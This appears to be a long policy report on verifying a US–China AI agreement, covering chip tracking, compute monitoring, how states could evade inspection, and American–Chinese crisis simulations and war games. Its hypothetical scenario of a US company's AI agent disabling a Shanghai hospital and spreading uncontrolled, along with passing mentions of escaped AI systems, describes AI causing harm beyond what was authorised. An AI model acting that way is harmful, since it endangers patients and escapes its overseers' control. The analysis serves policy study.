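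Monitoring also costs money, and in Gan's main example the two countries would stop finding it worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of these results is more useful than the dates. They still raise a problem for Plan A's five-year pause. Stopping the growth in chips as well as the training would keep the window from shrinking, but would cost industry much more.

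Gan's example also shows that inspection can deter cheating without being very reliable. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, and few presidents would accept those odds on a matter of national survival.

### Counting chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into following new chips, finding undeclared ones and checking what the declared ones do. New chips are the easiest to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC produces nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and check that it arrives at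 a declared data centre. A country could still divert chips in transit, but it could not yet build a secret factory for frontier chips.

The existing stock of chips is harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest could also be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 percent of the total, compared with the 1.5 percent that Plan A expects inspectors to miss. But Epoch AI used only public information, and inspectors with access to sales records and official declarations should do better.

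Chips could also report their own position. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, a quick one proves that the chip is nearby. Each chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, but a state that extracted the key could have another device reply in the chip's place.

A registry reveals how much computing power a country has and where it is, but not model weights or algorithms. If it included military sites, a rival could also use it to choose targets.

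### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites and electricity records can reveal undeclared sites. How well they work depends mostly on a site's size, measured here by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power.

| Size in H100s | Power use | What is visible outside | Detection by satellite if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on a small building | Reliable |
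| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Practically impossible |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones. A site that a government tried to hide would be even harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

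Electricity records show which customers draw a large, steady load day and night, but these include cryptocurrency mines and some factories as well as data centers. The inspected government could also tell its utilities to withhold or falsify the figures. Countries can use satellites without anyone's permission, and because rivals already photograph each other's territory, doing so exposes little that is new.

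Whether these limits matter depends on what the agreement bans. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about a month, at a site satellites would probably miss. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the threshold at 10²⁷, which would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months. Satellites could help enforce a high threshold, but enforcing a low one would depend almost entirely on chip counts and human sources. Detection gets harder as better algorithms force the threshold down.

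### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector standing beside a server can learn almost nothing about what it is doing. The simplest technical solution is to restrict how chips communicate. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions mostly requires sending text. Inspectors could therefore hinder training but still allow the chips to answer questions by letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. Inspectors would not need to see any code, so few secrets would be at risk. A developer could try to get around the restriction with training methods that need less communication.

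Other methods are meant to establish what the chips computed. A chip could keep a signed log of its own work. This would give the most complete information, but each government would have to trust that the other had not hidden a weakness in the chip during design or manufacture. Sensors can instead measure a data centre's power use for comparison with the work the operator has declared, though a small violation could fall within the margin of error.

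Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that neither side would have to take on trust. It would work in five steps:

1. Simple devices on the network cables copy the traffic entering and leaving the servers. They turn it into hashes, short digital fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone altered the data.
2. The inspecting side receives the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data.
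3. The inspecting side later picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them.
4. The data go into a sealed group of computers inside the same data centre. Each side supplies machines it trusts, and a third party supplies others. They all repeat the computation and check it against the agreed rules.
5. If the machines agree, a short answer in a fixed format leaves the sealed area, and both sides see it.

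Random checks can be powerful even when they are sparse, because inspectors need to find only one violation. If they examine one record in a hundred and a forbidden project leaves 300 records, the chance that they miss all of them is about 5 percent.

The cheat has some advantages too. It can build a copy of the monitoring system and practise on it until an attack works. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that published work on verification could guide evaders. The taps also monitor only the data centres where they are installed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which presents a design for such a device, does not cover undeclared computers.

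Anomalies could also be hard to interpret, because a mismatched fingerprint could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, so that they don't mistake every fault for cheating or overlook actual violations.

### Inspectors and employees

On-site inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that nobody has rewired the monitoring equipment. Visits work best at declared sites, so a country that cheated would keep its forbidden chips elsewhere or move them between visits. Many arms control treaties therefore allow challenge inspections, in which one country demands to see a suspicious site. According to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, countries have tended not to use this right when a great power backs the suspect. In a US-China agreement,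 the suspect would itself be a great power, and an accusation could upset trade talks or a summit. AMC Insights suggests letting unusual computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that neither country has to accuse the other.

Employees can reveal what sensors would not detect, such as a hidden data centre or a secret government order. Inspectors could interview engineers separately and look for contradictions, and staff could report violations through a protected channel. Large AI projects need many people, which makes secrets harder to keep, but a government could choose a small, loyal team. In either country, an employee who told foreign inspectors about a military project would risk prosecution as a spy unless the agreement protected the disclosure. Interviews can expose anything the employee knows, so the two sides would need to limit the questions strictly.

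Intelligence agencies can look for the same violations without the other side's consent. But a government that detected cheating this way might be unable to show its evidence without revealing the source, which would make it hard to persuade other countries.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining six ways to detect violations: records made by chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88 percent. In practice they would not be fully independent, since a state that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach the people inspectors interview.

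### What is ready

Two surveys of verification methods broadly agree that those relying on people are close to ready and the technical ones are not. The surveys are *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) and a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts.

| Method | Estimated readiness | Survey |
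|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips on site | Possible immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Less than a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to set up, but of uncertain effect | Baker and colleagues |
| Secure processors added beside existing chips | One to two years of development, then about a year to make and install | Scher and Thiergart |
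| Secure location reporting built into chips | At least two years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Network taps, sensors and records made by chips | Open to evasion until research advances substantially | Baker and colleagues |

These periods start when serious work begins, so they do not mean that the tools should exist by now. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues similarly thought countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that treaty proposals still depended on technology that had not reached the necessary standard, such as reliable metering inside chips.

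Engineers tested several parts of a future verification system in 2026. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which slowing the connections between AI chips hindered training more than ordinary use, as the theory predicted. The engineering firm Amodo built a prototype that limits the connections of small groups of chips, and has begun testing ways to prove that a computer's memory contains nothing hidden. The researchers Hausenloy and Li gave Anthropic's Claude power, temperature and memory readings from a set of chips and had it judge whether the chips were training a model or running one. The device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is still only a design, though a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

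None of this is close to what a determined state would face in practice. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes three measures, any one of which would make its author confident that monitoring could substantially slow secret training. Inspectors could account for more than 95 percent of all computation, wipe the computers' memory every few minutes, or repeat computations so exactly that almost no hidden information could get out. The author knew of no prototype that achieved any of these. Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks would take hours, so memory wiping looks far too slow for now.

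An agreement could still be verified today, contrary to McGuire's claim. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that countries could pause training now by shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Confirming that a data centre is shut down is much easier than confirming what its chips are computing. Better tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work. Lacking those tools mainly makes an agreement more expensive, perhaps too expensive for any government to sign.

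IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This would require little of either side compared with an agreement, and neither would have to decide yet whether it wanted limits.

### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. War on the Rocks uses the case to show that no technical expert could have supplied the right number, because each government had to decide how much doubt and how much spying it would accept.

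AI makes this trade-off harder than it is for missile silos, because a rival could obtain a model that cost billions of dollars by stealing a few files. This adds weight to Chinese fears of espionage. War on the Rocks adds that better AI would help inspectors find violations but would also let them infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected side would then want to share less data, and domestic critics could use the resulting doubt to demand more of it.

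Nuclear inspectors have reduced the problem by developing instruments that measure a warhead's radiation and show only whether it passes or fails, without revealing the design. The sealed computers in Cankaya's system would do much the same for AI. They are the most sensitive part of the system because the inspecting side's machines would handle the other side's models directly. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter.

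Lawfare describes an early demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code together before running it. Programmers can write a program that keeps and sends only the agreed answer, whereas a human inspector remembers whatever he sees. But this was an easy test, because the British institute and the American company already work together. Two rival intelligence services would look for flaws in the code and the hardware it runs on, and might not disclose any they found.

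Researchers in China are also interested in these methods. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), from the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao Qian, favours cryptographic methods that can prove a claim about a model without revealing its weights or data. In November, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They consider checks by people, mathematical proofs and hardware monitoring, and say all three need more testing and talks with the authorities. If experts from both countries designed the tools together, each government would have less reason to suspect a trap in them.

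### Training limits, safety tests and military promises

A limit on training is the easiest of these promises to verify, because inspectors can treat it as an accounting problem. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator can prove how 7.1 million of them were used, the remaining 100,000 would allow about 1.4 × 10²³ operations at 40 percent of full speed, well below the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴. But eight such months would provide enough for a prohibited run, so inspectors would have to keep a running total and watch for a developer that divided one run among several sites. In principle, they would not need to know what the permitted models were for.

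To verify a safety test, inspectors must examine the model itself and confirm that it is the one the company uses. They could confirm this by comparing fingerprints of the weights. Some Nvidia chips can already run a test in a protected area that hides the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would stop a capable state.

Even a perfectly secure test may measure the wrong thing, since researchers are still learning how to tell whether a model is dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends examining the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. That would catch more problems than a single test, but it would also reveal far more about the company to a foreign auditor. Relying on companies' own reports would avoid this exposure, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier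 AI* (2025) warns that such reports cannot replace outside checks.

Promises about military use are the hardest to verify. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Most of the methods above look for large amounts of computing, but a drone can choose a target using a small onboard chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries could restrict the use of weapons data in training frontier models, but add that small systems may be enough for narrow military tasks.

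Cheating with large models would also be hard to detect. An army could use the same approved model to plan fuel deliveries and to select targets. Cankaya considers this kind of violation, using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, the hardest to catch. Inspectors would have to read soldiers' prompts and the model's outputs, which no army would show its main rival.

Inspectors could not easily tell whether a human had really made the decision to attack, because an officer who approves a target after two seconds leaves the same record as one who thought about it. A government could also keep its promise for years and then change the software on the first day of a war, so inspectors would report the violation too late.

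The repeated game suggests that a country would gain little, if anything, by breaking a promise to keep nuclear launches under human control, so that promise needs little checking. The temptation to cheat is strong on a promise about drones that fire on their own, and inspectors have the least chance of noticing violations of it in time.

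## What simulations with American and Chinese players have shown

When inspectors report a breach or a warning arrives by hotline, officials still have to guess the other side's intentions, and they may guess wrong. Exercises that brought American and Chinese players together give some evidence of how such mistakes happen, though most dealt with ships, aircraft and disputed islands, and very few with AI.

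### The carrier that moved away

Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, has spent more than 15 years organising crisis simulations and discussions with Chinese participants. The simulations concerned military crises, not AI. Swaine and Iain Johnston of Harvard University led the American side. The China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, a Beijing organisation with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), led the Chinese side, whose players were scholars, former officials and retired officers. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the American military's Pacific Command paid for the project, according to *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, Swaine's 2026 Quincy Institute manual for American officials.

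Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door game from the 2010s about a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, an American ally. To calm things down, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the disputed area and expected Beijing to relax. The Chinese team became deeply alarmed, which took the Americans completely by surprise. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* explains that the carrier was now outside the range of Chinese missiles, but its aircraft could still reach the fight. To the Chinese players, this looked like preparation for combat.

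The Chinese players were right that the carrier could attack from its new position at less risk to itself. They were wrong only about the purpose of the move, which they could not have learned from the ship's position. The Americans could have explained the move in advance, but a government planning an attack would have offered the same explanation. They would have been more convincing if they had given up something useful in an attack, for instance by sending the carrier too far away for its aircraft to take part.

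In another game, a Philippine coast guard vessel collided with a Chinese surveillance vessel, and the two countries ended up in an armed conflict that eventually drew in the United States. According to the Quincy Institute manual, players on both sides have often been well aware of the danger and looked for ways to de-escalate, so this outcome was not typical. Swaine uses the games mainly for examples, so his accounts are better evidence that a particular misreading can happen than of how often it does. He also wants the two governments to invest more in crisis management, and misunderstandings support that case better than uneventful games would.

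### How each side misread the other

The table lists misreadings that the two Quincy Institute publications draw from simulations, in some cases with support from real crises.

| Signal | What the sender meant | How the other side tended to take it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States moves a carrier away from a dispute | Restraint | Preparation for an attack |
| China issues warnings or deadlines but moves no forces | Restraint for now, with force to follow if necessary | A bluff |
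| China sends coast guard ships instead of warships | A limited response | Aggression just below the level of war |
| China does not reply at first | Its leaders have not yet agreed on a position | Hostility or obstruction |
| A Japanese ship with the name of a 1930s imperial warship takes part | Nothing, as far as the Americans knew | An insult |

Several of these mistakes stem from different ideas of deterrence. Some PLA writers argue that keeping Washington uncertain helps to deter it, while American commanders prefer to move important forces into position quickly to give themselves options. Each approach makes the other side more nervous. Chinese players and PLA writers have also suggested that preparing to strike can itself count as a first strike. A Chinese leader who took that view could fire first and regard it as self-defence, perhaps only because an American carrier was in a good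 position to attack.

The teams also had trouble telling who spoke for the other government. Americans were unsure which Chinese media outlets carried authoritative messages and could miss a signal. Chinese players tended to believe what officials told them privately over public statements, but they paid most attention to where American forces were going, so a diplomat's assurance did little to reassure them while ships were moving.

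Both sides tended to assume at first that everything the other did was part of a plan. If American forces deployed around the time an ally acted, Chinese players were more likely to conclude that Washington had encouraged the ally. Their suspicion was stronger when the deployment was larger or the timing was closer.

China's silence after an incident caused a different problem. Before replying, the Chinese leadership wants to settle who is to blame, whether the event could be an accident, and whether it happened near Chinese territory or close to an important political date. It also considers whether the other side's actions are excessive and whether a third country such as Japan acted at the same time. Americans tend to push for an early call between the presidents. This can backfire, because a Chinese president who has to speak before his government has decided what happened may take a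 rigid and accusing line to protect himself at home.

Real crises offer some support for this finding. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing at first refused to communicate. The manual suggests that decisions have probably become quicker under Xi, though problems remain. According to an article in China-US Focus, a hotline for AI incidents would probably not be worth much, because earlier crisis lines between the two countries have worked badly.

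Chinese players sometimes proposed ground rules early in a crisis: neither side should benefit at the other's expense, each should give full notice before acting, and neither should make long-term changes to the situation on the ground. Swaine thinks these rules could encourage some restraint, especially the last one, though he accepts that they can sound self-serving. An American might see them as a way to limit what Washington can do.

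The two governments also disagree about what crisis talks are for. American officials want procedures that stop a crisis from getting worse. Chinese officials suspect such procedures would let the United States continue the activities that cause crises, such as military patrols near China's coast, and they want to discuss those activities first. Participants in unofficial talks worked around this disagreement and agreed on guidelines that include escalating slowly and not assuming that a slow reply is hostile. Officials had discussed many of the guidelines but not adopted them by August 2026.

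Beijing could raise a similar objection to the AI incident channel. If American companies kept running dangerous experiments and Washington kept sending notices about the accidents, Chinese officials might reasonably ask for fewer experiments.

### Two cyber games in 2011

The closest precedent for a joint game about an AI incident is a pair of exercises on cyberattacks, reported in the Mail & Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012). The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington organised them with CICIR, the research institute tied to China's Ministry of State Security. They took place in Beijing in June 2011 and in Washington that December. Officials from both governments came as observers but ended up taking part, which made the games Track 1.5.

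In the first game, each side explained what it would do if it were hit by malware as advanced as Stuxnet, the virus that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. In the second, the players knew the attack had come from the other country. Jim Lewis, who organised the games on the American side, said the first went well and the second "not so well".

His remark is weak evidence, because it comes from one American who was also frustrated by Chinese hacking, and other things may have changed between June and December. Still, the difference is plausible, and it matters for AI. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might quickly trace the traffic to American servers. Like the players in the second game, its officials would then know where the attack had come from, but they still wouldn't know whether anyone had ordered it.

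### Scenarios in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University has included scenarios about AI itself. It grew out of a forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019 and began that October. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the first three rounds. According to the South China Morning Post, these covered off-limits targets, data and rules for AI weapons. The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute funded the meetings, which took place in third countries and, during the pandemic, online.

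By early 2024, the experts agreed that AI weapons should respect the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. At their ninth round, in Munich that February, they compared official American and Chinese definitions of six terms, including autonomous weapons and lethality, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian writes that Track 2 meetings between the two countries now also cover loss of control over AI, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks.

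Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the dialogue's scenarios. She described them at Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The first were simple hypotheticals meant to get participants away from prepared positions. They already included AI and the use of nuclear weapons, which participants were willing to discuss. Later scenarios involved AI-made disinformation and the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon.

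When the teams met in person, they moved on to actual games. Americans and Chinese played on the same team and dealt with a mistake by an AI system during a conventional war. Schneider made sure nobody could tell from her scenarios whether the United States or China had made the mistake.

This is a good way to find dangers that both sides want to avoid, because players do not have to defend their own government. But the trouble over the carrier arose because each team had to guess what a rival was doing, and this approach removes that problem. Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese players, recalled that almost everyone stressed the need to keep humans in the loop. That is evidence that the experts want the same thing, but little evidence of whether they would believe each other if an American or Chinese weapon had misfired.

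The two teams took turns writing the scenarios, and their choices revealed which dangers worried each side most. The Chinese participants were generally more doubtful that artificial general intelligence would arrive soon, although Xiao said experts in China argue fiercely about it. Schneider thought the more important question was when leaders would believe that a machine was good enough to make large strategic decisions. People who don't expect artificial general intelligence soon may take an urgent warning about an out-of-control AI system for a negotiating trick. The Chinese delegates in Geneva reportedly dismissed the subject as academic.

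Later work by the dialogue's members explains why an accident is hard to recognise from outside. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a military AI crisis into four phases: the initial cause, an action, its effects and the response. The cause may be a technical failure or a government's decision, but the injured country sees only what the system does, so it has to choose a response before it knows the cause.

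In the same publication, Colin Kahl, who has led the American delegation, suggests a joint list of ways AI can fail and a standard procedure for communicating when a military system has unintended effects. He also wants the two governments to agree on how to check that a crisis message is genuine, since AI can now imitate an official's voice or writing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua recommends joint crisis simulations to reduce suspicion. He warns that a human who supposedly controls a weapon may have little chance to intervene, so a government's claim that humans were in control would need evidence.

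### The pilot and the algorithm

A second group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the time of the official talks in Geneva. The news site DefenseScoop spoke beforehand to two of the American participants, the retired general Jack Shanahan and a former senior official who did not want to be named. Its report, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, describes a role-play from the dialogue series involving two countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land. Because of a faulty algorithm, one country's weapon hit the other's plane and killed the pilot. The country that owned the weapon then had to show that it had not meant to kill anyone.

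The players quickly recognised that, with relations between Washington and Beijing so tense, nobody would believe such a claim. A military could support it only if it had worked extensively on safety and openness before the accident. The former official called this an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to agree on broad principles. He was American, and the Chinese participants might describe what they learned differently. But his conclusion fits the carrier game, where the other team also could not see the Americans' intentions.

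The experts therefore worked on standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents. Neither country would likely let the other lead an investigation into its armed forces. The harder question was how China, for example, could be confident that the Americans had found a weapon's fault and would not use the weapon until they had repaired it. The American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials before going to Thailand, where it hoped to finish the proposed standards.

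Two published documents probably came from this series, judging by their subjects and dates. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* is a draft that followed two years of consultation with Chinese, American and other experts. Shanahan said the group was working on a voluntary code when he joined in about 2020. According to CNAS (2024), a Track 2 group with American, Chinese and international delegations produced model practices for testing military AI in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion.

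A discussion of acceptable error rates at the meetings caused a quarrel. A Chinese participant said something like "we need a 75% safety level", and the Americans could not believe that he would accept a 25 percent risk of an accident. He then asked what the cost would be and suggested, "One dead American?" The former official thought he might have been joking.

One man's remark is poor evidence of how much risk the Chinese military would accept, and he may have been joking. The figure also means little until both sides know what it measures. A weapon that caused an accident in one of every four uses would endanger its own army, so he may have had a different measure in mind. American and Chinese negotiators could easily have the same argument about AI models, where a "failure rate" might refer to single answers, whole tasks or months of operation.

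Shanahan found that the two sides had also been misunderstanding each other about lethal autonomous weapons, partly because a Chinese term might translate as "platform" where the Americans would say "system". They understood the differences only after both sides wrote down their definitions.

### Knowing the people opposite

Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, attributes much of the trust between the two teams to simple arrangements. They published nothing for the first few years. They left time for dinners and private conversations, and the relationships formed there helped the dialogue survive when the pandemic forced it online. Each team also wrote memos on how AI systems fail, and after reading them, neither could easily claim that the other was ignorant of the dangers. Meserole told the Brookings webinar that this mattered because a country that thinks its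 rival does not understand the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety too.

The dialogue still depended on politics. Xiao said that new sanctions made meetings more difficult. In a podcast conversation with Edelman, Ryan Hass of Brookings recalled that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing, while others brought sudden progress.

Xiao believes the experts have built trust in one another, while Edelman says the two governments have none. Both can be right. The experts have learned that their counterparts usually mean what they say in meetings. This does not show that either government would keep a promise it could break unnoticed, because a former official can be honest about his own views without knowing what his government will do.

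Personal contacts can still carry a message when there is little trust. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans. He did not mind, because the Americans wanted their views to reach Beijing, and Chinese intelligence would deliver them faster.

To make better use of such relationships, Swaine proposes a "non-conversation" channel, in which one or two people on each side, ideally former officials with close ties to their governments, could explain confusing signals without committing anyone. Similar channels have helped in the past, but none exists today, according to the Quincy Institute manual. In the carrier game, a trusted American might have persuaded the Chinese team to at least consider an innocent explanation.

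The Chinese contact would also have to be willing to pass that explanation on. Chinese officials tend to delay or withhold bad news for fear of punishment, and Xi's purges have given them more reason to be careful. A good personal relationship would help much less if the contact were afraid to tell his superiors that their reading of events might be wrong.

### The simulation nobody has published

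No known published account describes a joint simulation in which Americans and Chinese, each playing their own government, faced an escaped AI system or had to operate a verification agreement. Such games may have taken place in private, since these groups value discretion. The mixed-team games and the exercise with the dead pilot simulated accidents involving military AI, but with fictional or unnamed countries. The cyber games used real countries but did not involve AI.

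Predictions about how the two governments would interpret each other's actions in an AI crisis therefore rest largely on analogy. Some of Swaine's findings probably carry over, because they concern how governments make decisions. Beijing would take just as long to agree on a position before replying, and the delay would be more dangerous if an AI agent was spreading by the minute. But the distinction between coast guard ships and warships has no obvious equivalent in AI. An AI accident may also start inside a private company, and the military games offer little evidence about whether Beijing would believe that Washington had not been in control.

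The gap is even wider for verification. Suppose a record from a Chinese data centre does not match its digital fingerprint, and Chinese engineers blame a software error. In the repeated game, any false alarm ended the agreement, but real governments might investigate and carry on. A joint game could explore whether American officials would accept the Chinese explanation, and whether Chinese officials would accept a similar one from Americans.

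Sceptics cannot cite a joint game in which Chinese players exploited an AI agreement, and supporters cannot cite one in which an incident channel prevented retaliation.

At a workshop in Washington, Schneider gave several groups a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030, with autonomous ships and aircraft on both sides. The groups considered how the crisis would unfold depending on which confidence-building measures were already in place. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* mentions no Chinese players. Researchers could use the same design, with a Chinese team and an escaped AI agent, to compare a crisis in which the incident channel works with one in which it does not. They would need several runs with different players to learn much, because one stubborn participant could decide the outcome of a single game.

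### An illustration: the hospital in Shanghai

The hypothetical case below applies misreadings from the military simulations to the earlier example of an American company's AI agent that attacks a hospital in Shanghai.

The agent disables the hospital's computers during the week of an important Communist Party meeting, when Chinese leaders are especially anxious not to look weak. The company tells Washington six hours later. The president's advisers want to keep the agent out of military computers and show Beijing that they are not planning an attack, so they disconnect several military networks from the internet. Chinese officials see American forces making themselves harder to hit while American servers are attacking a Chinese hospital. Their reading is reasonable because the disconnected networks, like the carrier, are in fact safer.

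Washington then sends a notice through the incident channel and asks for a call between the presidents that evening. Chinese officials are still trying to find out who is to blame and whether the attack could have been an accident. Xi does not take the call. By the next morning, some American officials see his silence as a sign that China is preparing to retaliate.

On the same day, the US Commerce Department publishes new limits on chip exports that it has been drafting for months. The officials who wrote them know nothing about the hospital. In Beijing, the attack, the disconnected networks and the chip limits look like parts of one plan.

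In the scenario, Chinese investigators break into the AI company's network to find out what the agent is, which they consider evidence gathering. The company also works for the Pentagon, and American officials cannot tell whether the intruders are copying files or preparing to destroy them. The Quincy Institute manual warns that Chinese leaders may underestimate how threatening such an intrusion looks. Both governments now have to explain a break-in, although neither has so far done anything it considers aggressive.

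Before disconnecting the networks, Washington could have told Beijing why. It could also have postponed the chip announcement and let technical staff talk before asking for the presidents to talk. Its first notice could have given the time, place, exactly what had happened and any casualties. Track 2 participants have proposed that the two militaries exchange the same facts after an incident at sea or in the air.

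Beijing could have confirmed within an hour that it had received the notice and said that a full answer would take longer. This would have committed it to nothing and removed one reason for the Americans to fear retaliation. But the two governments would need to agree on such a reply and practise it beforehand. Otherwise, a junior official in Beijing that night might be too afraid of making a mistake to send even that.

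## What simulations of a US–China AI race have shown

The attack on the Shanghai hospital starts as an accident that neither government wants. A different problem arises if one country seems about to build AI so powerful that the other could never catch up. The government that is behind could seek an agreement, race harder, or attack its rival's laboratories and data centres while it still can. The government that is ahead must decide whether to offer terms or press on.

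Several research groups have put these choices to players in role-played simulations. None of the organisers of the games below reports a Chinese team. In some games other people play Chinese leaders, and in others China's moves come from a script. The results are therefore better evidence of how Americans might react to a Chinese breakthrough than of what Beijing would do.

### Attacking to stop a rival

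RAND, a non-profit research organisation that has run war games since the early Cold War, designed a game called Breakwater to study preventive attacks, which are meant to protect a lead in AI or stop a rival from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Such attacks could involve military force, hacking or other means that go beyond normal peacetime rivalry. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (29 April 2026) says the game examines when a competitor would attack, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks it will take, and what makes the contest more or less stable.

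China's willingness to attack an American AI company could depend heavily on how soon its officials expect that company to reach AGI. If they think AGI is five years away, they can spend the time improving their own laboratories, and an attack now would risk a war over something that may never happen. If they think it is three months away and the company's lead would be permanent, waiting looks much more dangerous. They might accept a serious risk of war to delay the company by a year, even if their estimate of its progress was wrong.

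RAND presents what it learned from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Breakwater also has to allow attacks, since they are its subject, so an attack in one run would be weak evidence that real governments would attack. A pattern across many runs would be more informative, for example if players attacked only when they thought AGI was close.

An older game, Intelligence Rising, has produced attacks of this kind. Four teams typically play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies, competing for researchers, data and computing power. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI. The developers have become more worried about this. They also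 found that companies often stress safety when talking to governments but neglect it internally.

"Sometimes" could mean one game in three or one in thirty. The developers designed Intelligence Rising partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it may steer players toward dramatic outcomes. They also observed that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress in the game but did not stop it, and made relations between the players less stable. A government that bombed a chip factory might therefore start a war and only delay AI progress.

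### Americans facing a Chinese breakthrough

RAND's largest series of simulations, the Day After AGI exercises, examines what American officials would want to do in an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Between 10 and 16 people meet for two hours. They usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

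In the first turn, an expert briefs the players, who discuss options prepared by their fictional staff and recommend a course of action. The second turn brings new developments, usually bad ones, and at the end the players reconsider their first decision. RAND writes the scenario for both turns beforehand and nobody plays China, so no opposing player can retaliate if a team recommends an attack.

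By October 2025 RAND had run 52 of these exercises, using nine scenarios. The total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Rich Girven, who works on the series, wrote that its goal was "not prediction but preparedness". RAND mainly wants to know what information, abilities and plans officials would wish they had.

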